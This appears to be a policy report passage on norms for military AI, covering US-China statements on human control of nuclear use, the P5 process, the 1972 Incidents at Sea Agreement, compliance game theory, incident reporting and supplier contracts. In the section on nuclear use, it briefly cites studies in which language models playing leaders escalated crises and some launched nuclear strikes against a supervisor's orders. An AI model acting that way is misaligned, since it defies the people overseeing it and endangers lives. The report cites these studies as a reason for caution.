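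A government seems to gain little from letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons, whatever its rival does. The main exception is a government that fears a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a reply. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though by most accounts it left the final step to duty officers. By contrast, a side that refrains from using AI to find targets faster may lose battles. So far, the United States and China have agreed on the use of software in nuclear launch decisions but said very little about its use in targeting.

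### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Joe Wang, a former US official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Wang thought "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

American and Chinese officials held one day of talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. They issued no joint statement and announced no second round. That month a US State Department official had also urged China to match a 2022 American commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. RSIS (2024) recommended that future talks prioritise human control, because both countries had already supported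 work on norms elsewhere.

Relations then got worse. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse the REAIM text in Seoul, which called on states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024).

Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI. He called human control "a good place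 to start", according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

China may have accepted in Lima what it refused in Seoul because the Lima wording is narrower. The Seoul text covered every action concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but the Lima statement covers only the decision. The setting probably mattered too. In Lima, China was one of two equal authors, but in Seoul it would have been signing a text that American allies had drafted.

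### Human control in nuclear command

A decision to launch comes near the end of a series of steps. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, planners prepare options, a leader chooses one, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. The leader may have only minutes, because a missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour and one fired from a submarine can arrive much sooner.

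The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, so either government could use AI at every other step without breaking it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov's judgment was about whether the warning was real, and a leader who receives a confident but false warning from software can still make a fully human decision to retaliate.

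Still, the statement has some value. It rules out the most extreme design, and officials on either side can quote it if the other country appears to be building such a system. The US Congress wrote a similar policy on human control into a defence law the following month. But neither government offered a way to check the other's command system, and neither is likely to, because these systems are among the most secret a state has.

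Other governments asked for more in the General Assembly, where a December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, led by Mexico, called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of these systems and to publish policies confirming it. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, much less support than the general resolution on military AI received that month. None of the five recognized nuclear powers voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against. The United States had affirmed the resolution's central idea with China a year earlier, under a different president. Its wider hostility to UN work on AI is one likely reason for its vote. All five powers also dislike states without nuclear weapons setting conditions on their arsenals.

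### What the five nuclear powers discuss

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France share a forum called the P5 process. It began in 2009, when Britain invited the other four to a conference in London. It has no treaty or secretariat, the members take turns coordinating it, and all five must agree before it can issue anything. Of the groups in this field, it is the closest to an informal minilateral grouping of rivals.

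Officials compare their nuclear doctrines, discuss how to reduce the risk of war and prepare for conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They have also discussed a ban on producing material for bombs and their obligations towards regions that have declared themselves free of nuclear weapons. China led the work on a shared glossary of nuclear terms, first published in 2015. The glossary is useful because two governments that mean different things by "deterrence" can easily misread each other's statements.

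The group's best-known text is its statement of 3 January 2022, in which the five leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and made nuclear threats during the war. The five have kept meeting since, mostly through lower-level officials. The group has lasted, but what it can do has depended on relations among its members.

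AI has no settled place on the agenda. The 2022 statement did not mention it, and the five have no public joint position on it. But the United States, Britain and France pledged in a joint paper for the 2022 treaty conference to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. After Lima, Russia was the only one of the five that had not made such a pledge with another nuclear power. A five-power sentence on human control would therefore only require Russia to join and the five to agree on wording.

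Russia could bargain with its consent, as it did with procedural questions in Geneva. Its agreement would also show little about how it uses AI in its warning systems. The best argument for raising the subject is that officials who already explain their doctrines to one another could also explain which tasks they would never give to software.

### The September 2026 agreement

Biden's AI talks did not continue in any regular form under President Donald Trump. Trump and Xi discussed technology again in Beijing in May 2026, but specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

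US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the next step on 20 September, when he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal. That was sensible, because the dispute over technology restrictions had taken up part of the Geneva meeting in 2024.

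After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments published matching commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They committed to setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

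In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, published by Axios, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. This matters for military AI because an incident could mean a civilian model helping criminals attack a bank or an uncrewed ship ramming a destroyer. A Treasury secretary negotiated the channel, but a navy would not normally contact the Treasury after a collision.

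On a separate track, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which mentions the agreement below its eight numbered items. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That would be a gain, since earlier contacts depended mostly on meetings between leaders. But the militaries still have to conclude the memorandum, and its public description does not mention AI.

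### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Bessent had spoken of sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead announced an understanding on military decisions, though accounts of the meeting differ.

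| Who gave the account | What the leaders said or agreed about AI |
|---|---|
| Bessent, on American television the next day | Humans should be involved in military decisions, and AI should not act alone in major military actions |
| Chinese state media, on Xi's remarks | The two countries should guard against security risks and keep AI under human control |
| Chinese state media, on Trump's remarks | The two countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" |

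The Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents human control as something Xi called for, not something the two leaders agreed on, and does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the leaders' positions as contrasting and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

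The evidence for the understanding on military decisions is the account of one American official, Bessent. His account may well be accurate, since human control is an established Chinese position and Beijing has not publicly contradicted him. But a government can ignore a spoken understanding more easily than a published one, and a later administration may not know exactly what the leaders said.

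Bessent's wording also varied. In the interview that Lawder and Chiacu reported, Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first version would forbid the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades. The last would allow almost everything, including the American strike on the school in Minab, because it requires only that a human be involved in launching an operation. A general could order an offensive and let software pick each target.

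Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. It meets the first section's test of a norm less well than the Lima statement does. The Lima statement is narrow, but both governments published it and anyone can tell what would violate it.

Other disputes could soon interrupt the contacts. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed those curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington among the tests ahead. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

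### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union managed a similar danger for decades. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft harassed one another so often that officers feared an accident would start a battle. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed near an American aircraft carrier in 1968. The United States proposed talks that year, and John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

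The agreement required ships to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and to use agreed signals. Crews could not drop objects near the other side's ships, shine searchlights at their bridges, or simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at them. Each government had to give a few days' warning of dangerous activities on the high seas. The Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the agreement only required ships watching one another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.

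This was a binding agreement, not an informal one, although the US Senate did not have to approve it. It renewed automatically every three years unless a government gave notice. It also required the two sides to meet every year, which kept the agreement in use. At these meetings, naval officers reviewed the year's incidents, often with photographs, and dealt with most complaints without publicity.

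Commonly quoted American figures put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year soon after the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Relations were improving at the same time, so the agreement cannot account for the whole decline. Better evidence is that the two navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. They held the 1985 meeting late because of a dispute over the killing of an American officer in East Germany. That year the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control.

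Several conditions made the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement possible. Sailors on both sides faced the danger themselves, and neither navy gained much from a collision. Each could see a breach as it happened and photograph it. By then the Soviet navy also operated far from home, so both fleets needed protection. The agreement limited no one's weapons, and it left out submerged submarines, whose movements both countries kept secret.

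The omission of submarines is the most useful one for thinking about AI, because most military AI is also hard to observe. One military can see the other's drone fly too close, but it can't see whether a commander checked a target list or how engineers tested a warning system. A complaint about either at a yearly meeting would have to rest on intelligence that the complaining side might not want to reveal. The people who build and run these systems also face little of the shared danger that gave naval officers a reason to cooperate, and they have no common rulebook like the one sailors already had for avoiding collisions.

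China has been a more difficult partner for the United States than the Soviet Union was, even at sea. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on maritime safety, and in 2014 they added voluntary rules for encounters. Chinese officials have long objected that safety rules help American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast. A weaker side can see some advantage in leaving a stronger one unsure of what is safe, and a government that thinks it is behind in AI could reason the same way. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined an American call about a Chinese balloon that US forces had shot down.

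### Great-power channels and everyone else

One argument for concentrating on two or five powers is that the worst danger lies with them. Russia and the United States own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and China's arsenal is growing. A treaty signed by a hundred other states would not stop a false alarm in one of these three countries. Talks among a few powers also avoid the objections of states that do not have the systems in question. Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons within a year of agreeing to talk, whereas the Geneva group has worked since 2014 without producing a rule. Unofficial experts can help with such talks. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, for example, sets out steps for the United States and China from an American and a Chinese perspective.

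The speed comparison is too favorable to the great powers, because one narrow sentence is much easier to write than rules for a whole class of weapons. It does support the more limited claim that nobody else can make this promise for them.

The first argument against relying on these channels is that they leave out some states. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no seat in the P5 process. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and large numbers of drones for four days, and a channel between Washington and Beijing sets no rules for them. Such a channel would also have given Iran no say in how the United States used Maven. Great powers may reduce the risk to each other while continuing practices that endanger everyone else, and the three versions of the Shenzhen understanding would allow many such practices.

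These channels also lapse when leaders fall out, as the Geneva talks and the maritime talks with China both show. Legal form alone would not fix this. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear arsenals, three years before it expired. The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived similar quarrels because navies needed it every week and officers, not leaders, ran the meetings. The planned memorandum between the American and Chinese militaries is the closest equivalent. It would be more likely to last if it named the officers who must meet, set a date for each annual meeting and covered uncrewed ships and aircraft, whose behaviour the other side can see.

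A channel between rivals and a wider forum can also do different jobs. The rivals can warn each other within minutes, which a hundred governments cannot do together. Other states can ask in public whether the rivals have kept their promises, and the General Assembly resolution invited such questions by asking for published policies. The great powers currently resist them, so outsiders have to judge the promises from short summaries that do not always agree.

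## Which military AI safety norms could an informal group sustain?

An informal group might be good at comparing test methods but very bad at limiting which targets a drone may choose, so it is easier to assess each norm separately. Proposals for governing military AI often stay general. Afina and Paoli (2025) argued that the specifics of why and how to regulate the technology are "consistently missing from the picture".

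Three tests help to predict whether a particular norm would last.

- Self-interest: does a state gain from following the norm even if others do not?
- Visibility: can others see whether it complies?
- Outsiders: does the norm fail if states outside the group ignore it?

A norm can last without passing all of these tests. If each state gains by following it whatever the others do, it hardly matters that no one can see who complies.

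### Matching and cheating

Some norms benefit a country only if other countries follow them too. Suppose two countries, A and B, could fit their uncrewed ships with the same warning light. The numbers in the table are invented, and A's score comes first in each pair.

| Warning light (invented scores) | B uses it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A uses it | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| A does not | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

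Both countries do best if both use the light, because their ships avoid collisions. A country that uses it alone has paid for equipment that the other side's captains do not recognize. Once both have adopted the light, neither gains by switching it off, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will adopt it. With these scores, A should adopt the light if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. A meeting at which both navies promise to use the light may be enough.

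A rule that commanders must spend a minimum time checking each target that software suggests works differently. These scores are invented too.

| Minimum checking time (invented scores) | B keeps the rule | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A drops it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each side scores more by dropping the rule, whatever the other does, so both drop it and score 1 instead of 3, and promising to keep the rule does not change the scores.

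Repetition can sustain the rule, because A can keep it until it catches B cheating and then abandon it for good. Suppose each side values next year's score at a fraction *d* of this year's, and cheating has a chance *q* of being caught each year. Keeping the rule forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating until caught is worth *V*, where *V* = 5 + *d*[*q*/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*V*]. Keeping the rule is therefore the better choice only if *q* is at least 1/*d* − 1.

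If *d* is 0.9, an 11% yearly chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If *d* is 0.6, the chance has to be 67%, and if *d* is below a half, even certain detection would not deter it. A government that fears losing a war this year cares little about next year, so its *d* is low, and a rule that holds in peacetime may collapse when it is most needed. The model also overstates how well monitoring works, because it leaves out false alarms, which would end some agreements that both sides were keeping.

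### What inspectors cannot see

Older arms agreements depended on things that inspectors could measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, so inspectors used a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this detector in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

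Better methods would solve only part of the problem. A drone that a pilot steers by radio can look exactly like one that picks its own targets, and the difference may be a single setting. Inspecting the software would not reveal later changes to it, and the inspector would need a copy, which is what the owner most wants to protect.

Many researchers recommend confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading another state without limiting its weapons. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, divides them into measures about capabilities, such as data exchanges and verification, and measures about behaviour, such as crisis hotlines and regular talks. The idea dates from the Cold War. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, 35 states agreed to give at least three weeks' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than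 25,000 troops. The Act was not a treaty, and its number of signatories shows that measures like these do not need a small membership.

Troops are visible, though, so a neighbour could tell whether an unannounced exercise was under way. For AI, the measures about behaviour look more promising, because a government can tell whether the other side answers the telephone without knowing anything about its software.

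### The norms for cyberspace

Governments have already tried to write norms for cyberspace, where conduct also depends on software. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in September 2026, looks for lessons for military AI talks and highlights areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence building. The history of the cyber norms also offers a way to try out the three tests.

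In 2015 a UN expert group from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. The group was small and decided by consensus, but it was not informal, because the General Assembly had set it up. An open-ended forum in which every UN member had a seat then took over the subject from 2021 to 2025 (RUSI, *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*). The forum's final report added little new, and RUSI's *UN Norms* calls the 2015 agreement the "high-water mark" of the negotiations.

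That success probably owed less to the group's small size than to its timing. Another UN expert group, with 25 members, failed to agree on a report in 2017, when relations among the big powers had worsened and the easier agreements had already been written down.

The norms have fared differently. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* lists some that serve a state's own interest, such as protecting the supply chain for digital products and encouraging people to report security flaws. A country that follows these has safer networks even if other countries don't. Another norm prohibits states from damaging each other's critical infrastructure, and the temptation to break it is strong. In December 2015, months after the expert group finished, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia had taken part in the group, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military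 intelligence officers over the attack.

In *A UN Effect?*, a study of how the European Union carries out the norms, Pawlak (2026) stresses that agreement alone does not shape international security and that the outcome depends mostly on what governments then do at home. This is encouraging for norms on testing or reporting, which a ministry can put into its own regulations, but it is a warning about norms of restraint against an enemy.

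### Six candidates

The table applies the tests to six norms that governments and researchers discuss for military AI. The answers are judgements, and several depend on how a group words the norm.

| Norm | Does a state gain by following it alone? | Can others see compliance? | Does it fail if outsiders ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing and evaluation methods | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Incident reporting | A little | Partly | Only if the outsider is the other party to the crisis |
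| Marking of autonomous systems | No, but both sides gain by matching | The mark is visible, the software is not | Yes, where outsiders operate nearby |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Usually | No | No |
| Limits on autonomous targeting | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, if the outsider is the enemy |
| Controls on transfers | Rarely | Hardware yes, software no | Yes, if outsiders sell the same thing |

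### Testing before buying

Shared testing methods are the easiest norm to sustain, because an army that tests a system properly protects its own soldiers, whatever other armies do. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, found that each state is working out alone how to buy AI responsibly, without shared lessons or even a common vocabulary. They want each military to keep enough expertise to test suppliers' claims, and they want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures. A small group could write these expectations together, and several buyers making the same demand would have more bargaining power than one.

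The group could not set a single passing score for military AI systems. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* argues that norms of responsible use depend heavily on the operation. A system that recognizes vehicles reliably in a desert may do badly in a city, so members can share test designs more easily than test results.

Members could also decide together when to repeat a weapon's legal review. Parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must assess whether using a new weapon would break international law. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests that experience with cyber weapons, which also keep changing, can help determine when an AI system that keeps learning needs a new review. A shared list of changes that trigger one would take members little effort and reveal no secrets.

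A tabletop exercise that UNIDIR ran at five regional consultations in 2025 gives some idea of what governments would ask for. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports the results. Participants played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems. For each system, every participant voted for three of ten possible safeguards.

| System | Safeguards that drew the most votes |
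|---|---|
| Electronic warfare, to disrupt the enemy's signals | Access to training data and test records; control of maintenance; a supplier duty to keep the system reliable |
| A swarm of uncrewed reconnaissance craft | A supplier duty to keep the system reliable; regular performance reviews; access to training data and test records |
| Decision-support software | Regular legal reviews; access to training data and test records; a supplier duty to keep the system reliable |

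Participants wanted the most legal scrutiny for the decision-support software, even though it does not fire weapons, because commanders would rely on it when deciding whether to use force. That priority is sensible after Minab, and it covers the systems that the Geneva talks leave out.

Independent third-party review got few votes for any system. Participants saw its value, especially for countries that lack expertise, but worried about confidentiality. At the West Asian and Middle Eastern meeting it received almost no votes, and many participants wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance. Participants at the European and North American meeting were more open to outside reviewers and had little interest in taking over maintenance. Many who wanted full control of maintenance admitted they lacked the engineers to do it.

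The votes show what the participants preferred, not what their governments would sign, and the two-month deadline probably favoured safeguards with quick results. Still, a group that began by demanding outside audits would apparently meet resistance in most regions. Contract terms that give every buyer the training data and test records would be much more popular.

There are also signs that governments will do this sort of work without pressure. Officials at the African consultation credited the previous year's meetings with encouraging new national strategies on military AI. They were judging a process they had taken part in, and a strategy falls well short of a test procedure, but nobody had to threaten or inspect their governments.

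### Reporting incidents

"Incident reporting" covers two practices that need separate treatment. One is a crisis notice, in which a government quickly tells another that a drone has strayed or malfunctioned. The other is sharing failure data so that others can avoid the same accident.

Like the warning light, crisis notices benefit both sides when both use them, and neither side gains much from using them alone. They need not reveal how a system works. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, says the minimum is named contact points, agreed procedures and some expectation of how soon a government must call. She argues that such channels do not require full trust, and that a crisis is the worst time to start building them. The channel that the United States and China announced in September could carry these notices once the two governments decide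 what counts as an incident.

A government can lie about a malfunction. If an autonomous boat rams a patrol ship, an honest government and an attacker would both blame a software fault. That explanation is more believable if the government also gives something up, for example by recalling every boat of that type or letting the other side examine the wreck. A group could agree on those steps in advance, although few navies would promise to hand over a wreck.

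In the second half of the UNIDIR exercise, participants reviewed an incident in which a system worked as intended and still caused harm, and then one in which it malfunctioned. The European and North American meeting skipped this part for lack of time. Participants elsewhere wanted governments to suspend the system at once, send specialists to retrace the decisions behind its use and check whether an enemy had interfered with it. They did not settle who would lead a joint investigation. They also worried that buyers in poorer countries would have no legal way to pursue a foreign supplier unless the contract said who was liable after the sale.

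Afina records a suggestion that governments report such incidents internationally so that others can learn from them. That would be useful, but secrecy becomes a serious obstacle here.

### The secrecy problem

A report about a failure becomes more useful as it becomes more detailed, and more dangerous for the same reason.

| What the report contains | How it helps other users | What an enemy learns |
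|---|---|---|
| That an accident happened | They can look for similar accidents of their own | Little, if the accident was public anyway |
| A general cause, such as old data or an operator who trusted the software too much | They can change their training and procedures | That the force had a weakness it is probably fixing |
| The conditions, such as fog or a type of camouflage | They can test their own systems in those conditions | When to attack, or how to hide |
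| The exact input and software version | They can reproduce the fault and repair it | How to cause the fault again |

Armies hide the weaknesses of their equipment, and AI gives them more reason to. If a whole fleet of drones runs the same model, an enemy who learns how to fool one can fool all of them until engineers retrain and retest the model. Romansky adds that the opacity of these systems and their potential importance in war encourage governments to keep more secret, and that this secrecy makes it harder for rivals to judge one another's strength.

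Armies that buy from the same supplier may all be using the same faulty component. If they keep what they learn secret, each may have to discover the fault through its own accident.

A small group makes it easier to share information about failures only if its members are allies. Allies often fly the same aircraft, already exchange intelligence under agreements that protect it, and would suffer from each other's failures. They could share the detailed conditions of a failure and perhaps the system's inputs. If even one member is a rival, the group can sensibly share at most the general cause, however small it is. Suppliers' commercial secrets can limit sharing even among allies.

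Civil aviation has partly solved the problem of getting people to report mistakes. American pilots can report theirs to a system that NASA has run since 1976 for the aviation regulator, and NASA removes details that would identify them. An informal military group would struggle to copy this. It has no staff to run the system, and removing names does little good in a group of eight if only one member owns the type of drone that crashed. A larger membership would hide the source better but give each member more reason to withhold reports.

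The general causes of a failure may be more useful than they appear. Any army could learn from the reported failures at Minab without finding out how to deceive Maven.

### Marking autonomous systems

A norm for marking uncrewed ships could build on signals sailors already use. Under the international rules for preventing collisions, a ship shows specific lights when it is fishing, towing or unable to steer. A light meaning "no crew aboard" would fit easily into that system, and captains would have a reason to learn it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement shows that even hostile navies will use common signals when both fear an accident.

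Marking a vessel as uncrewed can also invite interference, because a captain who knows it has no crew runs less risk of starting a fight. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, and Iranian ships seized American sailing drones twice in 2022. Both countries returned the drones within days. A marking agreement would therefore need a promise to leave marked vessels alone, and states would be tempted to break that promise, though not the marking rule itself.

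The light also cannot show how the vessel makes decisions. A crewless ship may switch from a human operator ashore to choosing its own course within an hour, and other ships could trust a light that changed with the software only as far as they trusted its owner. The light is most reliable if it signals only that nobody is aboard. Neither side would want to reveal its positions in wartime, so marking is a norm for peacetime encounters. It would have to include the states whose ships meet, which in the South China Sea means China.

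### Human decision on nuclear use

The United States and China had little to gain from letting software launch nuclear weapons, which made it easier for them to agree on their 2024 statement in Lima. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments that give governments further reason for caution. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some of twelve newer models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Both studies used models that are now out of date, and simulated crises poorly reproduce real ones, but no government would want to test in a real crisis whether its own system was safer.

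States' self-interest is strong enough to support the norm without verification, and the norm would survive even if a state outside the agreement ignored it. If North Korea connected a model to its missiles, the United States and China would be more worried but would have no new reason to do the same.

The Lima statement does not bar AI from the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot tell how far the US or Chinese government has gone in using it there. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its sensors and commanders made integrating nuclear command and control one of its five lines of effort. The strategy also relied on AI to make sense of incoming data.

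### Limits on autonomous targeting

A rule limiting which targets a weapon may choose, or setting how long a person must spend checking them, usually has the scores in the second table. The incentive to drop such a rule grows when an enemy jams the radio link, because only drones that can attack without their operators remain useful. The enemy cannot see that the rule has been dropped. A group that excluded the enemy would be asking its members to accept limits that the enemy had not.

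Some limits, by contrast, protect the forces using the weapons. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, which could identify and engage targets with little human input, shot down a British jet and an American one. An air force wants its allies' air defences to be limited and tested. NATO members would keep that kind of rule, since their own pilots are at risk.

Limits on where AI systems operate are also easier to observe than limits on their software. Participants in the UNIDIR exercise suggested keeping AI systems out of zones around sensitive infrastructure and protected objects. If a drone hits a hospital inside such a zone, everyone can see the damage, but not whether a person or the software chose the target. A ban on all attacks there would make that distinction irrelevant, but it would largely repeat existing law. Two opponents could still find a map of the zones useful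 if each believed the other would respect it.

### Controls on transfers

A state that refuses to sell a weapon gives up money and influence, and another supplier may take the order. The nuclear suppliers had few competitors, but many countries now make armed drones, and China sells them widely from outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar's trouble with intrusion software shows that a rule about code can easily restrict people it wasn't aimed at.

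Importers also object to controls. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, which governments endorsed at Seoul, warned that controls should not undermine fair access to AI outside the military. A group of rich exporters that ignored this warning would soon face the same complaints that nuclear suppliers have faced for fifty years.

A norm of keeping these weapons from armed groups has a better chance, because both supplier and buyer governments want it. Afina reports that participants, notably at the African consultation, welcomed the attention REAIM's texts gave to armed groups acquiring them. Few governments gain when this happens, although some arm such groups abroad when it suits them. The norm would work best for finished weapons, which have serial numbers and can serve as evidence after capture.

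Argüello reverses the idea of export controls by asking the buyer to do the checking. Before signing a contract, a government would find out which country's law the supplier answers to, who can update the software remotely and what access the supplier keeps. It would also make sure it can audit the system and end the contract. Buyers benefit directly from these checks, so the norm needs no enforcement and no agreement among sellers. The norm does little to stop a buyer from acquiring a dangerous system for harmful purposes.

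### Companies outside the room

Private companies build most of these systems but do not sit in the groups that write the norms, whereas governments led the work on nuclear weapons. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, points out that companies make the choices that shape a military system long before anyone deploys it. They select the training data and decide what the screen shows a commander and whether the system records its actions. In the UNIDIR exercise, participants wanted the screen to show estimates of civilian harm and wanted to know how a supplier had calculated any "success rate". A promise between governments affects these details only if somebody passes it on to the designers.

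Contracts are the most direct way for a group to sustain such norms. Goussac and Boulanin see the contracting stage as the point where a buyer can settle what the supplier must prove and who is responsible for a failure. Companies sometimes want stricter terms than governments do, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use shows. A group of states can improve its members' contracts, but a supplier's own limits last only as long as the customer accepts them or cannot find another supplier.

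A second approach is to write guidance for companies directly. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes a plan for voluntary guidelines, which the institute is developing with the UN human rights office. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups will contribute, and taking part does not commit a company to anything. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation have already joined, and some other contributors have asked not to be named.

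Voluntary guidelines could spread practices that companies are willing to adopt anyway, such as telling customers about flaws they discover after a sale. Companies will be less willing to adopt practices that delay deliveries, because a competitor that ignores the guidelines could win the contract. Firms therefore have the same kind of incentive to cheat as states do. Governments can weaken that incentive by refusing to buy from firms that do not comply. Anonymous contributions to the guidelines are a more awkward problem, because outsiders cannot compare what a company asked for with what the final text allows.

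In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun discuss the danger that companies' advice slides into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. They argue that keeping formal control of decisions with states, as many governments insist on doing, is not enough, because officials who cannot judge technical advice may follow it without noticing. The issue will soon be practical, because on 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution that mandates structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

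Companies could capture a small informal group especially easily because it has no staff to check their claims, often meets in private, and has fewer members who might object. But keeping companies away would not be safer, since the Wassenaar officials who wrote the rule on intrusion software went wrong by consulting too few outside experts. Members could at least publish which companies they consulted and what each one proposed. They could also share the cost of engineers who test suppliers' claims, so that a small defence ministry does not have to get its technical advice from the company selling it the system.
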